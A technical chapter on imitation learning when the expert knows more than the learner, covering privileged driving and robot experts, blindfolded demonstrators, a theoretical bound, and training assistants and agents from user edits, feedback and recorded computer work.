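Suppose the treasure is worth 10, the tiger costs 100, and one listen reveals for certain where the tiger is. If we ignore the discount for delay, opening a door at random earns −45 on average, while listening first earns 10k + 10. Listening is better than guessing whenever k is above −5.5. The true cost of listening is 1, or k = −0.1, so the agent would listen even with a poor estimate of the cost.

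The choice of k matters more when hearing is unreliable. In experiments, agents with a higher k listened more often and found the treasure more often, but at k = 1 they listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger maze that the agent saw as an image, a suitable k worked about as well as a hand-written reward. Other values made the agent explore too much or too little.

BIG never observes a reward, but it needs a simulator, a description of the features that rewards may depend on, and a list of the situations where exploring is allowed. In the experiments, the agent also started with the correct rule for updating its beliefs about the hidden fact. In a harder task, the agent would have to learn that rule, and the designer would have to work out which kinds of exploration are safe, with no examples from the expert to go on.

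## Demonstrations for cars and robots

Engineers who train cars and robots in simulators often give the expert program information that the learner won't have, because a simulator can easily supply the exact position of everything. The resulting learner is sometimes much better or much worse than it would be if they withheld that information from the expert.

### Learning to see and learning to drive

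A car that drives from camera images has to learn both to recognise what is on the road and to drive accordingly. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) taught these skills in two stages.

In the first stage, Chen and colleagues trained a privileged expert in CARLA, a driving simulator. The expert received an overhead map of the surrounding 64-metre square, showing lanes, traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians, instead of camera images. It learned by behaviour cloning from about four hours of driving by a hand-written autopilot. It predicted waypoints, the next few places the car should pass through, and a simple controller converted these into steering, throttle and braking. Because maps are easy to alter, the researchers could shift and rotate them so that the car seemed to have strayed, then move the waypoints to match. This gave the expert training examples of recovering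 from positions that the autopilot never got into.

In the second stage, the learner received images from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left". It learned to predict the privileged expert's waypoints, first in the recorded situations and then, using DAgger, in situations that arose from its own driving.

The privileged expert provides denser supervision than the autopilot's recordings. Each recorded frame contains only the path the autopilot took. The privileged expert can label any situation the learner reaches, and it can give waypoints for all four possible commands at once. At a crossroads where the autopilot turned left, the learner also gets examples of going straight on and turning right. Chen and colleagues measured what each kind of extra label added, using 25 routes in a town and weather not included in training.

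| Whom the learner copies | Labels for every command | Learner drives during training | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | No | No | 20% |
| Privileged expert | No | No | 16% |
| Privileged expert | No | Yes | 64% |
| Privileged expert | Yes | No | 96% |
| Privileged expert | Yes | Yes | 100% |

Copying a privileged expert worked no better than copying the autopilot until the extra labels were added. The 20% result probably understates how well direct copying can work, because earlier systems of that kind relied on disturbing the steering during data collection, and this one didn't. The test was also lenient because it ignored collisions and red lights. On a stricter benchmark, where a serious collision counted as failure, the finished learner completed 85% of routes in dense traffic and new weather, compared with 67% for the best earlier system.

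In a later version of the simulator, with no traffic, the learner and its privileged expert both completed every route in the weather they had trained in. In new weather, the expert still completed every route, but the learner completed only 70%. The expert's map looks the same in sun and rain, so the learner's remaining difficulty was probably with seeing rather than driving.

### Facts the learner can recover

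A well-informed expert is most useful when the learner can work out the same facts from its own observations. Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, studied a robot arm that pushes objects aside to reach one in the middle of a crowded surface. The arm often blocks the camera's view of the objects it is moving. The expert has every object's position at all times, while the learner gets only the positions of objects in view. To make up for this, the learner also has a complete view of the scene before it starts, a memory of what it has seen since, and a forecast of how the objects will move. The expert produces this forecast once, in a simulation, before the real arm begins.

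In 511 simulated scenes, the learner succeeded 90.7% of the time and the expert 96.7%. Replaying the forecast without looking succeeded only 43.4% of the time, so the learner was using what it saw. On-policy labels helped here too. With the same number of labels, a learner trained partly on situations it had reached itself succeeded 87.8% of the time, compared with 66.7% for one trained only on the expert's situations.

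On a real arm, the learner was arguably more useful than the expert. The expert needed every object's position, so the arm had to pull back about 17 times per attempt to let the camera see the objects. The expert succeeded 95% of the time and took 193 seconds on average, while the learner succeeded 90% of the time and took 67 seconds.

If the expert is a program, a designer can also keep using it and train a network only to estimate its missing inputs. Shcherba, Abel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Estimate, Don't Imitate* on five simulated tasks, such as turning a cube in a robot hand or tilting a tray to roll two balls to their targets. The expert takes object positions and speeds from the simulator. The estimator instead infers them from the last four camera frames, and the unchanged expert then chooses the action.

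Shcherba and colleagues trained the estimator with two losses. One measures the error e in the estimated inputs. The other measures how far the expert's action, given those estimates, is from its recorded action. When e is small, the second loss is approximately

eᵀ Jᵀ J e

where J contains the rates at which the expert's action changes as each input changes. An error that hardly affects the action therefore costs little, while one that changes it a lot costs much more. Training began with the first loss and gradually shifted to the second. With two balls on an open tray, this raised success from 28.9% with the first loss alone to 64.1%.

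In the cube task, the expert succeeded 82.6% of the time, and 77.2% of the time when it had to rely on this estimator. Learners that copied its actions from images succeeded less than 1% of the time, and so did a learner that received the expert's exact inputs. A network four times the expert's size, with three times the usual training, reached 7%. The expert's inputs fully determined its action, so poor imitation does not prove that a learner lacked information. All of these learners trained on fixed recordings, so compounding errors are a likely cause.

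In 2019, Chen and colleagues tried estimating the expert's inputs and got the opposite result. One network predicted the whole map from a camera image, and a second network used that map to drive. The system completed 30% to 39% of routes, or 58% to 65% after they added disturbed driving to the data. When images were slightly unfamiliar, the first network predicted wrong maps and the second then failed. Shcherba and colleagues' estimator probably did better partly because it had to predict at most 36 numbers.

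### LEAD and its three asymmetries

A learner cannot infer some facts from what it observes. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) examines how this harms learners that copy PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA. It describes three differences, called asymmetries, between what the expert and the learner have.

Visibility asymmetry means the expert reacts to things the learner's sensors can't detect. If a pedestrian is behind a parked van, the expert brakes, and the learner gets an example of braking on what looks like an empty road.

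Uncertainty asymmetry means the expert has exact measurements where the learner has estimates. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres per second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. An expert that needs 3.5 seconds to turn across its path can go. A learner whose estimates of speed may be 20% too low can't safely do the same, because the car might be travelling at 18 metres per second and arrive in 3.3 seconds. The expert's safe turn therefore teaches the learner to accept gaps that are too small for it.

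Intent asymmetry means that the expert follows a detailed route, while the learner gets a single target point further along the road. If that point is in the next lane, the learner has to guess when to change lanes.

Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the expert to ignore road users outside the learner's camera view, with allowances for weather and time of day. It also ignored traffic lights outside the view. The learner is not given the speed limit and only sometimes sees the signs, so the expert drove no faster than the traffic around it, even where the limit was higher.

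To deal with uncertainty, they made the expert more cautious. It braked near visible hazards even when its exact calculations predicted no collision, and it slowed down at night and in heavy rain. When turning across oncoming traffic, it treated approaching vehicles as larger than they were. In the example above, treating the car's front as 10 metres closer would reduce its arrival time to 3.3 seconds, so the expert would wait.

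They then trained the same learner on the same amount of data from each expert. The main measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation. A car that completes 80% of a route with a penalty factor of 0.5 scores 40. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres. The first two rows of the table compare the experts, and the other rows add changes to how the learner handles its route.

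| Training | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.51 | 83.56 |
| Restricted expert | 34.05 | 84.94 |
| Restricted expert, target point used earlier in the network | 40.70 | 87.26 |
| The same, with three target points | 42.13 | 89.29 |

Restricting the expert improved the learner's score by about half on the long routes and by a little over one point on the short ones. Each figure is an average over three trained learners, and both improvements are larger than the variation between learners. Penalties multiply, which helps explain why the improvement was larger on the long routes.

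Restricting the expert hardly changed its own driving score. Both versions scored 73 on Longest6 v2, and on Bench2Drive the original scored 97.0 and the restricted one 96.8. On Longest6 v2, however, the original completed every route, while the restricted expert completed 93% of the distance on average, so it must have made up the difference with fewer or milder violations. Driving scores alone would have given a designer no reason to prefer the expert that taught much better.

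The comparison changed both what the expert could see and how cautious it was, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Larger safety margins would help any learner that makes mistakes, even one that sees everything the expert does.

### More information about the route

The learner still steered too strongly towards its target point. If the point was in the next lane, the car would swerve towards it and ignore other traffic. Nguyen and colleagues traced part of this to a small network at the end of the learner, which adjusted the planned path towards the target after the rest of the network had processed the scene. They removed it and fed in the target point alongside the sensor data instead. This gave the learner no new information, but it improved the score by 6.65 points on the long routes and 2.32 on the short ones.

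They then gave the learner the previous, current and next target points, and switched to each new target earlier. This raised the score by 2.03 points on the short routes. The 1.43-point improvement on the long routes was smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the benefit on the long routes therefore came from better use of the route information the learner already had.

The one drawback of the changes was that the car strayed from its route more often. Its tendency to head for the target point had also been bringing it back after mistakes, which partly hid the problem of compounding errors.

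A designer can also address an information gap by changing the learner. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends either adding sensors or using a response that works whatever the hidden fact is. Nguyen and colleagues tried extra sensors as well as a cautious expert. A later version of their learner scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone and 52 with either laser or radar sensors added. Their best learner, which had both kinds of sensor and a larger network, scored 62, below the expert's 73.

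The learner still did poorly in unfamiliar places. In a town left out of training, with routes averaging 12 kilometres, it scored 3.52, compared with 36.30 for the original expert. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to compounding errors, which restricting the expert's information doesn't fix. They also note that their restrictions required detailed tuning for driving, and that they tested only a rule-based expert in simulation.

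### Finding the shared information automatically

*RAIL* presents a way to limit the information an expert uses without anyone having to list what to hide. One network turns the expert's observation into a short code, and another does the same with the learner's observation of the same moment. Training makes codes from the same moment similar and codes from different moments dissimilar. Information that only the expert observes doesn't help match the codes, so it tends to drop out of them. The expert then learns the task by reinforcement learning from its code alone, and the learner applies the same policy to its own code.

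The reward must not influence the codes. When it did, the expert's private information leaked back into them because it helped earn reward. In the task where only the expert can see which corner holds the target, the learner's success fell from 100% to 28%. When the reward did not influence the codes, a separate network could read the agent's position from the expert's code every time, but identified the target corner only 25.4% of the time, about chance level.

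In another task, the agent crosses a grid of obstacles. The expert sees every neighbouring cell, while the learner sees only the three in front of it and has to turn to see the others. An ordinary expert has no reason to turn. Behaviour cloning from such an expert succeeded 12% of the time and DAgger 15%, while *RAIL*'s method succeeded every time.

These results also help explain why a restricted expert can still be worth training. In a task with more complex observations, *RAIL*'s learner succeeded 98% of the time, compared with 78% for reinforcement learning directly from the learner's observations. *RAIL*'s expert acted on information that the learner could also recover, but received it in a form that was easier to learn from. The method requires matching observations from both viewpoints, and all the tests were in simulation.

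### Human operators who see too much

A designer can control what a human operator sees, though not the rules the operator follows. Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, trained small wheeled robots to push scattered boxes into a bin. An operator drove one robot with a joystick, either looking at the whole arena or watching only the live video from the robot's camera. Each condition produced about an hour of data.

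The camera view presumably made the operator's job harder, and the researchers note that some of the driving may have been less efficient for the team. Yet every policy trained on the camera-view demonstrations moved boxes substantially faster than its counterpart trained on the other set. The tests used real robots, but each result came from only three runs.

Giving the operator the robot's view is not enough if the operator already knows what the robot has to find out. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team placed a block outside a two-armed robot's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand. The team collected demonstrations in three ways and tested each resulting policy 30 times.

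| What the operator did | Correct hand | Block picked up and placed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the block directly and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Used the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Used the robot's view and leaned the robot over to look first | 100% | 60% |

In the first two cases the learner could only guess which hand to use. In the third it could copy both the search and the choice that followed. It still failed the task 40% of the time, because choosing the correct hand doesn't guarantee a good grip.

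### Blindfolded experts

Matsumoto and colleagues gave the operator the same view as the robot. Zisselman and colleagues went further and hid from the operator some things that the learner could see.

They used two computer games as well as the peg-insertion task. In Maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In Heist, the player has to collect coloured keys and open matching locks to reach a gem. Twenty volunteers played 200 levels of each game twice, once seeing the whole level and once seeing only the area around their character, an eighth of the picture's width in Maze and a sixth in Heist. The learner received the complete picture in both cases.

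Both kinds of learner scored close to the maximum on levels they had trained on, but those that copied blindfolded players did better on new levels of both games. After training on 100 mazes, the learner that copied fully sighted players scored 3.35 out of 10 on new mazes, and 3.65 with more than twice as many demonstrations. The learner that copied blindfolded players scored 6.37. An earlier learner, trained on a million steps of play by a reinforcement-learning program (about ten times as much data), scored 4.46.

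Masking the hole helped the robot arm with the peg shapes used in training as well as with new ones. It raised success from 71% to 96% for the square and from 67% to 96% for the star. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a learner that has copied a search is better at handling changes in lighting and small errors in the arm's movement.

A blindfold can help even if it doesn't hide exactly the right thing. In another test, the researchers covered the operator's whole image with random noise. With light noise, the learner succeeded 96% of the time with one new shape and 79% with the other, far more often than without a blindfold. With moderate noise, the success rates fell to 58% and 62%, and with heavy noise even the operator often failed. The best amount of noise was therefore between none and heavy.

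### What the bound says about a blindfold

Zisselman and colleagues' theorem limits how much reward a learner loses, on average over new tasks, compared with the best policy for each task. Leaving out constant factors, the loss is at most

R · H · [ E_gen + E_opt + √( I · |A| · log(|A|/δ) / m ) + log(|Π| · m/δ) / n ]

R is the most reward available in one attempt and H is the number of steps, so R · H allows for every mistake losing a lot of reward. Each of the four terms in the brackets represents a different source of error.

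| Term | Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| E_gen | The expert's actions differ from the best ones for the task | A more capable expert |
| E_opt | The trained learner fails to reproduce some recorded actions | Better training |
| Square-root term | The learner has examples of only m tasks | More tasks, or a less informed expert |
| Last term | The learner has only n demonstrations of each task | More demonstrations per task |

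I is the mutual information between the task and the expert's internal state, which is everything the expert tracks when choosing an action. I is large for a player who sees a whole maze and plans a route that fits only that maze, and smaller for a player who sees only the nearest walls and relies more on habits that work in any maze. |A| is the number of possible actions and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, so a smaller δ gives more certainty but a looser bound.

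The theorem assumes that the training tasks are random draws from the same collection as the new ones. It also assumes that the expert always chooses the same action after the same history, and that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Representing that policy usually requires a memory. For example, a person searching a maze avoids places they have already been. A learner with a memory can suffer from latching, although the theorem doesn't treat that problem separately.

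The theorem also requires the numbers of actions and policies to be finite. Zisselman and colleagues explain how to relax this requirement for policies, but continuous actions are harder to handle. The robot arm's movements are continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the peg experiment.

The bound is also far too loose to predict a score. Maze has four moves and a limit of 500 steps. If I is 1, δ is 0.05 and the omitted constant is 1, the square-root term alone allows a loss greater than all the available reward until m reaches about 4.4 million mazes, and the experiments used at most 200. The theorem is therefore useful mainly for showing which changes should help, and the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

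### When a blindfold costs performance

Zisselman and colleagues argue that a blindfold often reduces the expert's performance only slightly, because E_gen can stay at zero when the only reward is for success. Then a player who tries two dead ends before finding the cheese does as well as one who goes straight there. If every step counts, the blindfolded expert is no longer optimal. They cite a result showing that, for the best possible expert with limited information, this shortfall grows only with the logarithm of H.

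Depending on the peg's shape, the blindfolded operators took between 1.2 and 2.8 times as many steps as operators with a clear view. A learner tends to copy such extra movement. In a separate experiment, the Maniformer team mixed demonstrations containing pauses and detours into a robot's training data. When these made up 80% of the data, the robot copied about 90% of the extra distance in the demonstrations and took 29% longer to finish. Those detours came from awkward controls and served no purpose. The blindfolded operators had a reason to search, but copying their search wastes time if the learner can see what they were looking for.

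A blindfold is also unsuitable where a wrong attempt does serious harm. An operator can safely press a peg against the wrong part of a board and try again, but a driver who tests whether a gap in traffic is wide enough by driving into it could cause a crash.

### More information or less

LEAD and the blindfold both restrict the expert, but they remove different kinds of information. Nguyen and colleagues removed facts that the learner couldn't observe, which narrowed the information gap between expert and learner. The peg task had no such gap, because the operator and the robot had the same camera images before the blindfold was added. The problem was more likely that a few peg shapes are too few to learn how a hole's shape determines the right angle. A search works for many shapes and is easier to learn from a few. It fits this explanation that the blindfold helped more when training covered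 two shapes than when it covered five. With hundreds of shapes, a learner that copied fully sighted operators might catch up and also be faster.

Giving an expert more information is easiest to justify when the learner can recover the same facts from its sensors or memory. The expert can then learn the task faster and label any situation the learner gets into, as in *Learning by Cheating* and the cluttered-surface task. If the learner can't recover a fact, the designer should hide it from the expert or give the learner a way to observe it. Designers face the same choice with language models whose teachers have seen the answer.

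Hiding information from the expert that the learner does have makes sense when there are few training tasks, failed attempts do little harm and speed matters little, provided the expert can still succeed. Designers can't tell from these conditions exactly how much to hide in a new task. The Maniformer team recommends training a small model on early demonstrations and testing it on a real robot before collecting the rest.

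## People who use a system as its experts

People who steer robots to produce training data know that they are giving demonstrations. Most people who use a program are only trying to get something done, while the company that runs it records how they do it. These records are cheap and plentiful, but nobody has made sure that users act on the same information the learner has.

| Record | The user's action | What the user may have known | What the learner sees |
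|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes | The next click or typed text | The purpose of the task, habits, anything read on paper or another device | Screenshots and input events, sometimes a stated task |
| Edit to a draft | The revised text | Own taste, the recipient, facts from elsewhere | The request, the draft and the revision |
| Accepted or rejected suggestion | Yes or no | What they were planning to write | The suggestion, the text around it and the choice |
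| Follow-up message | The next message | What they had hoped for, and what happened when they tried the answer | The conversation so far and the message |

In all four cases, the record usually leaves out the person's purpose. People rarely write down why they want an email sent or what would make a summary useful, because they already know.

A designer also has to decide whose behaviour the learner should reproduce. Cloning users' messages produces a model that writes like a user. If users often complain "no, I meant the other file", the model learns to complain when it should learn which file to open. A user's edit to the assistant's output comes closest to a demonstration, because the user finishes the assistant's work. Recorded clicks can also serve as demonstrations for an agent that operates a computer. A follow-up message only describes what the assistant should have done, often incompletely.

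### An edit that depends on a phone call

Suppose a user asks an assistant to tell Priya when the site visit is. The assistant finds the visit in the calendar and drafts "Dear Priya, I hope this message finds you well. Our visit will be on Tuesday." But that morning the building manager phoned the user to say the lift is out of order until Wednesday. The user changes the email to "Hi Priya, our visit will be on Thursday."

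Here O is the request and the calendar, A is the revised email, and U is the phone call and the user's taste in emails. Behaviour cloning makes the whole revision more likely, so the assistant learns to drop the pleasantries, which is useful, and to write "Thursday" when the calendar has Tuesday, which isn't. One example has little effect. But if users change the date in 20% of such drafts for reasons the assistant can't see, the averaged policy also changes the date in 20% of emails, and the assistant can't tell which emails need the change.

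To infer a preference, a learner looks for a lasting wish that would explain the user's edit. "Writes to Priya informally and briefly" explains the new greeting and the missing pleasantries, and will help with the next email. "Prefers Thursdays" would explain the new date, but is false. A careful learner would conclude that the date came from something it couldn't see and infer nothing about dates. It can work out the user's taste over time because that taste will affect later edits too, whereas the phone call that changed the date happened only once.

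Neither approach teaches the assistant to ask whether the calendar is up to date, because the user never demonstrates asking.

### Learning preferences from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tested whether a model could infer preferences of this kind. GPT-4 played a user who edited summaries and emails. The user wanted different formats for different sources, for example bullet points for an encyclopedia page and questions and answers for a film review. The assistant, also GPT-4, was not told the preferences or the name of the source.

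Their method, CIPHER, adapts the model through its prompt instead of retraining it. After a user makes a substantial edit, the model writes a short description of a preference that would explain the edit, and the program stores the description with a numerical representation of the document. For each new document, the program retrieves the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents and adds them to the prompt.

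Over 200 documents, the best versions of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An assistant given the true preferences would have reduced it by 86% and 94%. Inferring one preference for all documents led to more editing of summaries than learning nothing, because the user wanted different things from different sources. When three people edited summaries to fit a stated preference, they left 60% of CIPHER's unchanged, compared with 77% from the assistant given the true preferences. All the preferences concerned style, so the results apply to the greeting in Priya's email but not to the date.

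Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, retrained the model instead. They point out that one edit supplies three kinds of training data: the revision is a demonstration, the revision and the draft form a comparison in which the revision is better, and the amount of editing is a penalty for the assistant to reduce. In Priya's email, the user changed or deleted eight words for tone and only one for the date. An assistant that minimised this penalty would therefore give far more weight to tone than to getting the date right.

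They simulated strong users, who corrected a draft to match every part of their preference, and weak users, who corrected it to match only some parts. They trained models on 10,000 or 20,000 edits from one kind of user but always tested them with strong users. The table shows the average number of tokens changed per token of the draft, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong users | Summaries, weak users | Emails, strong users | Emails, weak users |
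|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copy the revision | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the revision to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

In Misra and colleagues' tests on summaries, training a model to copy users' edited drafts helped a lot when users had corrected everything and hardly at all when they hadn't. A partly corrected draft still contains faults that the model is being trained to copy. Training on comparisons between the original and edited drafts requires only that the edit be an improvement, but used alone it made summaries for strong users worse than no training did. No method was best in every setting, and the study didn't test training on edit cost.

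Accepting or rejecting a suggestion provides less information than editing it. Rejecting a line of code shows that the programmer didn't want it, but not what they wanted instead. An accepted line may be right, or just close enough to fix later.

### Models that imitate users

Sometimes the designer does want to reproduce the user, for example to test an assistant in thousands of conversations without recruiting people. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models on the users' side of 343,951 conversations from WildChat. People had shared these chats in return for free access to GPT models. Since users rarely state their whole purpose at the start, GPT-4o summarized in general terms what the user wanted from each finished conversation. The user model then learned to predict each of the user's messages from this summary and the conversation so far.

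Their results give a rough idea of how much a user's words depend on an unstated purpose. On a separate set of conversations, the larger model's perplexity, which is the exponential of its average log-loss per token, was 14.92 without the summary and 7.42 with it. Log-loss therefore fell from 2.70 to 2.00. The difference of 0.70 is an estimate of the mutual information between the purpose and the user's words. It is probably too high, because GPT-4o had read the messages the model was predicting and the model had always had a summary in training.

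Models trained as assistants are poor at simulating users. In one test, a simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, answered its own question 61% of the time, while the larger user model did so 6% of the time. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) found that, across a range of open models, task accuracy did not predict how well a model wrote the user's next message.

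As an assistant on mathematics and programming tasks, GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when the trained user model did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower figure more realistic. But the trained user model also conveyed less of the necessary information, about 76% compared with 85% for GPT-4o, and often added its own demands. Some of the drop may therefore come from faults in the simulation, and no real users attempted the same tasks for comparison.

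A designer who simulates the user can also show the user's purpose to a teacher model. In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), the teacher has access to the simulated user's goals and beliefs when it writes replies, and a student model that has only the conversation learns from those replies.

A system can also learn to predict what its user will do on a screen. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) used a month of phone screenshots from 20 people, about 1,800 hours in all. A vision-language model turned these into 360,000 short descriptions of actions. Given the last 16 actions, the paper's system, LongNAP, looked up its earlier notes on the person's habits and predicted the next eight. Its predictions scored 0.38 on average for similarity to what the person did, where 1 is a perfect match. The same model fine-tuned directly on the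 actions scored 0.21. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions reached 0.5, the threshold for being mostly correct.

The same model judged similarity and supplied LongNAP's training reward, so the comparison favours LongNAP. However, two of the researchers compared predictions by hand and preferred LongNAP's most often.

A good prediction of what someone will do isn't necessarily good advice. In an example from the paper, LongNAP's notes record that a researcher puts off writing papers. An assistant that imitated this researcher would put off writing them too, though the researcher presumably wants help finishing them.

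### Learning from follow-up messages

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled 108 conversations by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' follow-up messages. Most of it was negative, such as a rephrased request or a correction.

They then tried training two smaller models on this feedback. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and the models learned from the rewrites. With data from WildChat, using the complaints raised one model's score on short test questions from 6.38 to 6.86 and the other's from 5.77 to 6.32. On longer and harder questions, the scores fell from 28.0 to 23.4 and from 51.7 to 31.8. Some of the noise may have come from the program that found the complaints. Checked against the hand-labelled conversations, it found 36% of the feedback, and 61% of the messages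 it flagged were feedback.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that user feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation misses its value. They had two models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. With feedback, the share of revisions that fixed the problem rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, a judge model given the original request but not the feedback picked that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller.

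Liu and colleagues' results fit this account. Their automatic judge preferred rewrites that used the complaint to rewrites from scratch in 19% of cases when it was given only the first request, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint. Without the complaint, the judge rather than the learner is missing information about what the user wants. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan, a judge given only the first message has no basis for favouring the vegan one.

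The evidence that real feedback fixes answers is weaker than the percentages make it seem. To decide whether each problem was fixed, a model checked whether the revision followed the feedback, and a revision written with the feedback in view will naturally follow it more often than one written without it. The model's decisions agreed well with a person's for errors the researchers planted (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less for real feedback (a kappa of 0.24).

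Some feedback also applies only to the person who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model select feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it selected only 47.9%. Training on the rest would average over users' circumstances, so some people who asked only for pasta would get a vegan recipe.

A more recent method uses each follow-up without first classifying it. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) trained models to move towards the answer they would have given had they seen the user's next message. Training on 14,000 conversations raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 49.3% to 51.9% on a general test of answer quality and from 83.9% to 85.0% on following instructions. Gains were smaller with randomly chosen conversations, and the score on hard mathematics and coding questions fell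 slightly.

Plain behaviour cloning of the assistant's answers in the same conversations lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's score for answer quality from 37.9% to 18.9%. The assistant in a conversation log is often a worse expert than the model that learns from it. Many of these answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in over half of the conversations.

### Recordings of people at work

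Recorded computer work most closely matches the driving examples, because the agent must produce the same clicks and keystrokes as the person. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 22,625 tasks from annotators, using software that recorded the screen, mouse and keyboard as they worked on their own computers. The average task took 18.6 steps.

Even the screenshot paired with a click must be chosen carefully. At the moment of the click, the pointer is already on the right button, so a learner could succeed by clicking wherever the pointer is. Wang and colleagues therefore used a frame from before the pointer began to move.

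Fine-tuning on the screenshots and actions alone produced an agent that completed 4.4% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of computer use. The recordings contained no reasons for the actions, so Wang and colleagues used another model to generate them from the goal, the history, the screenshots and the action the person had taken. With this reasoning and other changes, their largest model reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test. The two results aren't a controlled comparison, but they also report that adding recordings without reasoning helped little.

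The written reasons are plausible reconstructions and may not be the annotator's own. If the annotator picked a supplier because a colleague had recommended it, the model might attribute the choice to the price on the screen. The agent would then learn to choose suppliers by price, even though the annotator hadn't.

Other projects use existing demonstrations. *Watch and Learn* (2025) and *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) infer the clicks and keystrokes in tutorial videos, much as Baker and colleagues did for Minecraft. Tutorials have the advantage that the presenter usually explains the purpose aloud.

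An agent can also use a recording without copying its actions. *Work2Skill* (2026) turned 350 recorded demonstrations into written instructions, and agents did better with these than with any other method compared. *UI-Mate* (2026) gives the agent a demonstration as guidance, which the agent should override when the current screen differs. This keeps the general procedure and leaves out details specific to one person's files.

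### Mistaken users and missing ones

Users usually know what they want better than anyone else, and they have direct evidence when they report that a program crashed. They have no such advantage on general facts. If a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a learner that treats every correction as a demonstration will learn the mistake, and the test of whether a revision follows the feedback would count the false answer as fixed. Only the user can say whether an email sounds too formal, but a designer can check factual corrections against a reliable source before training on them.

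Users may also want things that a developer shouldn't reproduce. Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praised models for complying with requests the models should have refused. These users were right that they had got what they wanted, but their praise doesn't meet the condition that an expert's behaviour be worth reproducing.

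A lack of feedback from users is hard to interpret. Misra and colleagues treat an unedited draft as one that needed no changes, but a user may have sent it without reading it. People who give up on an answer often leave, so conversations with follow-ups overrepresent those who thought it was worth trying again. Shaikh and colleagues' 20 phone users all used their phones for at least an hour a day, which excludes light users.

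Consent also affects which work gets recorded. Wang and colleagues' annotators signed consent forms and chose what to submit, so their recordings probably contain little private or confidential work. An employer can record work that is more typical, but employees may object. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Meta told its American staff it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots to train agents, with no way to opt out on work laptops.

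More than 1,500 people signed a petition against the programme. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that the company then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or request an exemption. In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that Meta had suspended the programme after the protests and an internal leak of the recordings. Accounts conflict on whether any model was trained on the data.

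Pauses in recording protect employees' privacy but create new gaps between what the expert knows and what the learner knows. If a manager pauses the recording to read a confidential salary file, then resumes it and cuts a budget, the learner sees the cut but not the file that explains it.

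## Human-written text and whether its imitators are capped at human level

Most of the text used to train language models comes from people who never used one. They wrote novels, news reports, research papers and forum posts for other people to read. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token across a very large collection of such text. They then fine-tune it on example answers.

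Pretraining a language model is behaviour cloning too, with whoever wrote the text as the expert. The model generates text by drawing each token from the probabilities it has learned, so it continues a recipe roughly as recipe writers would.

The comparison with driving is imperfect because a steering log records a driver's actions in order, while a finished page doesn't show how it was written. An author may write the last paragraph first, delete the second and spend an afternoon on one sentence. The model learns to produce the same page from left to right without going back.

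### What the writer had and the page lacks

A writer's hidden information takes several forms, and a reader can recover some of them more easily than others.

| What the writer had | Example | How a reader might recover it |
|---|---|---|
| Events witnessed | A reporter watched a warehouse burn down | Only from another record of the fire |
| Experiments run | A chemist measured a yield of 62% | By repeating the experiment, or partly from theory |
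| Hours of thought | A mathematician took a month to find a proof | By thinking, with enough time and ability |
| Discarded drafts | A poet rejected nine versions of a line | By guessing, since many drafts could lead to the same line |
| A plan for the rest of the text | A novelist chose the murderer before writing chapter one | By working it out from the clues |

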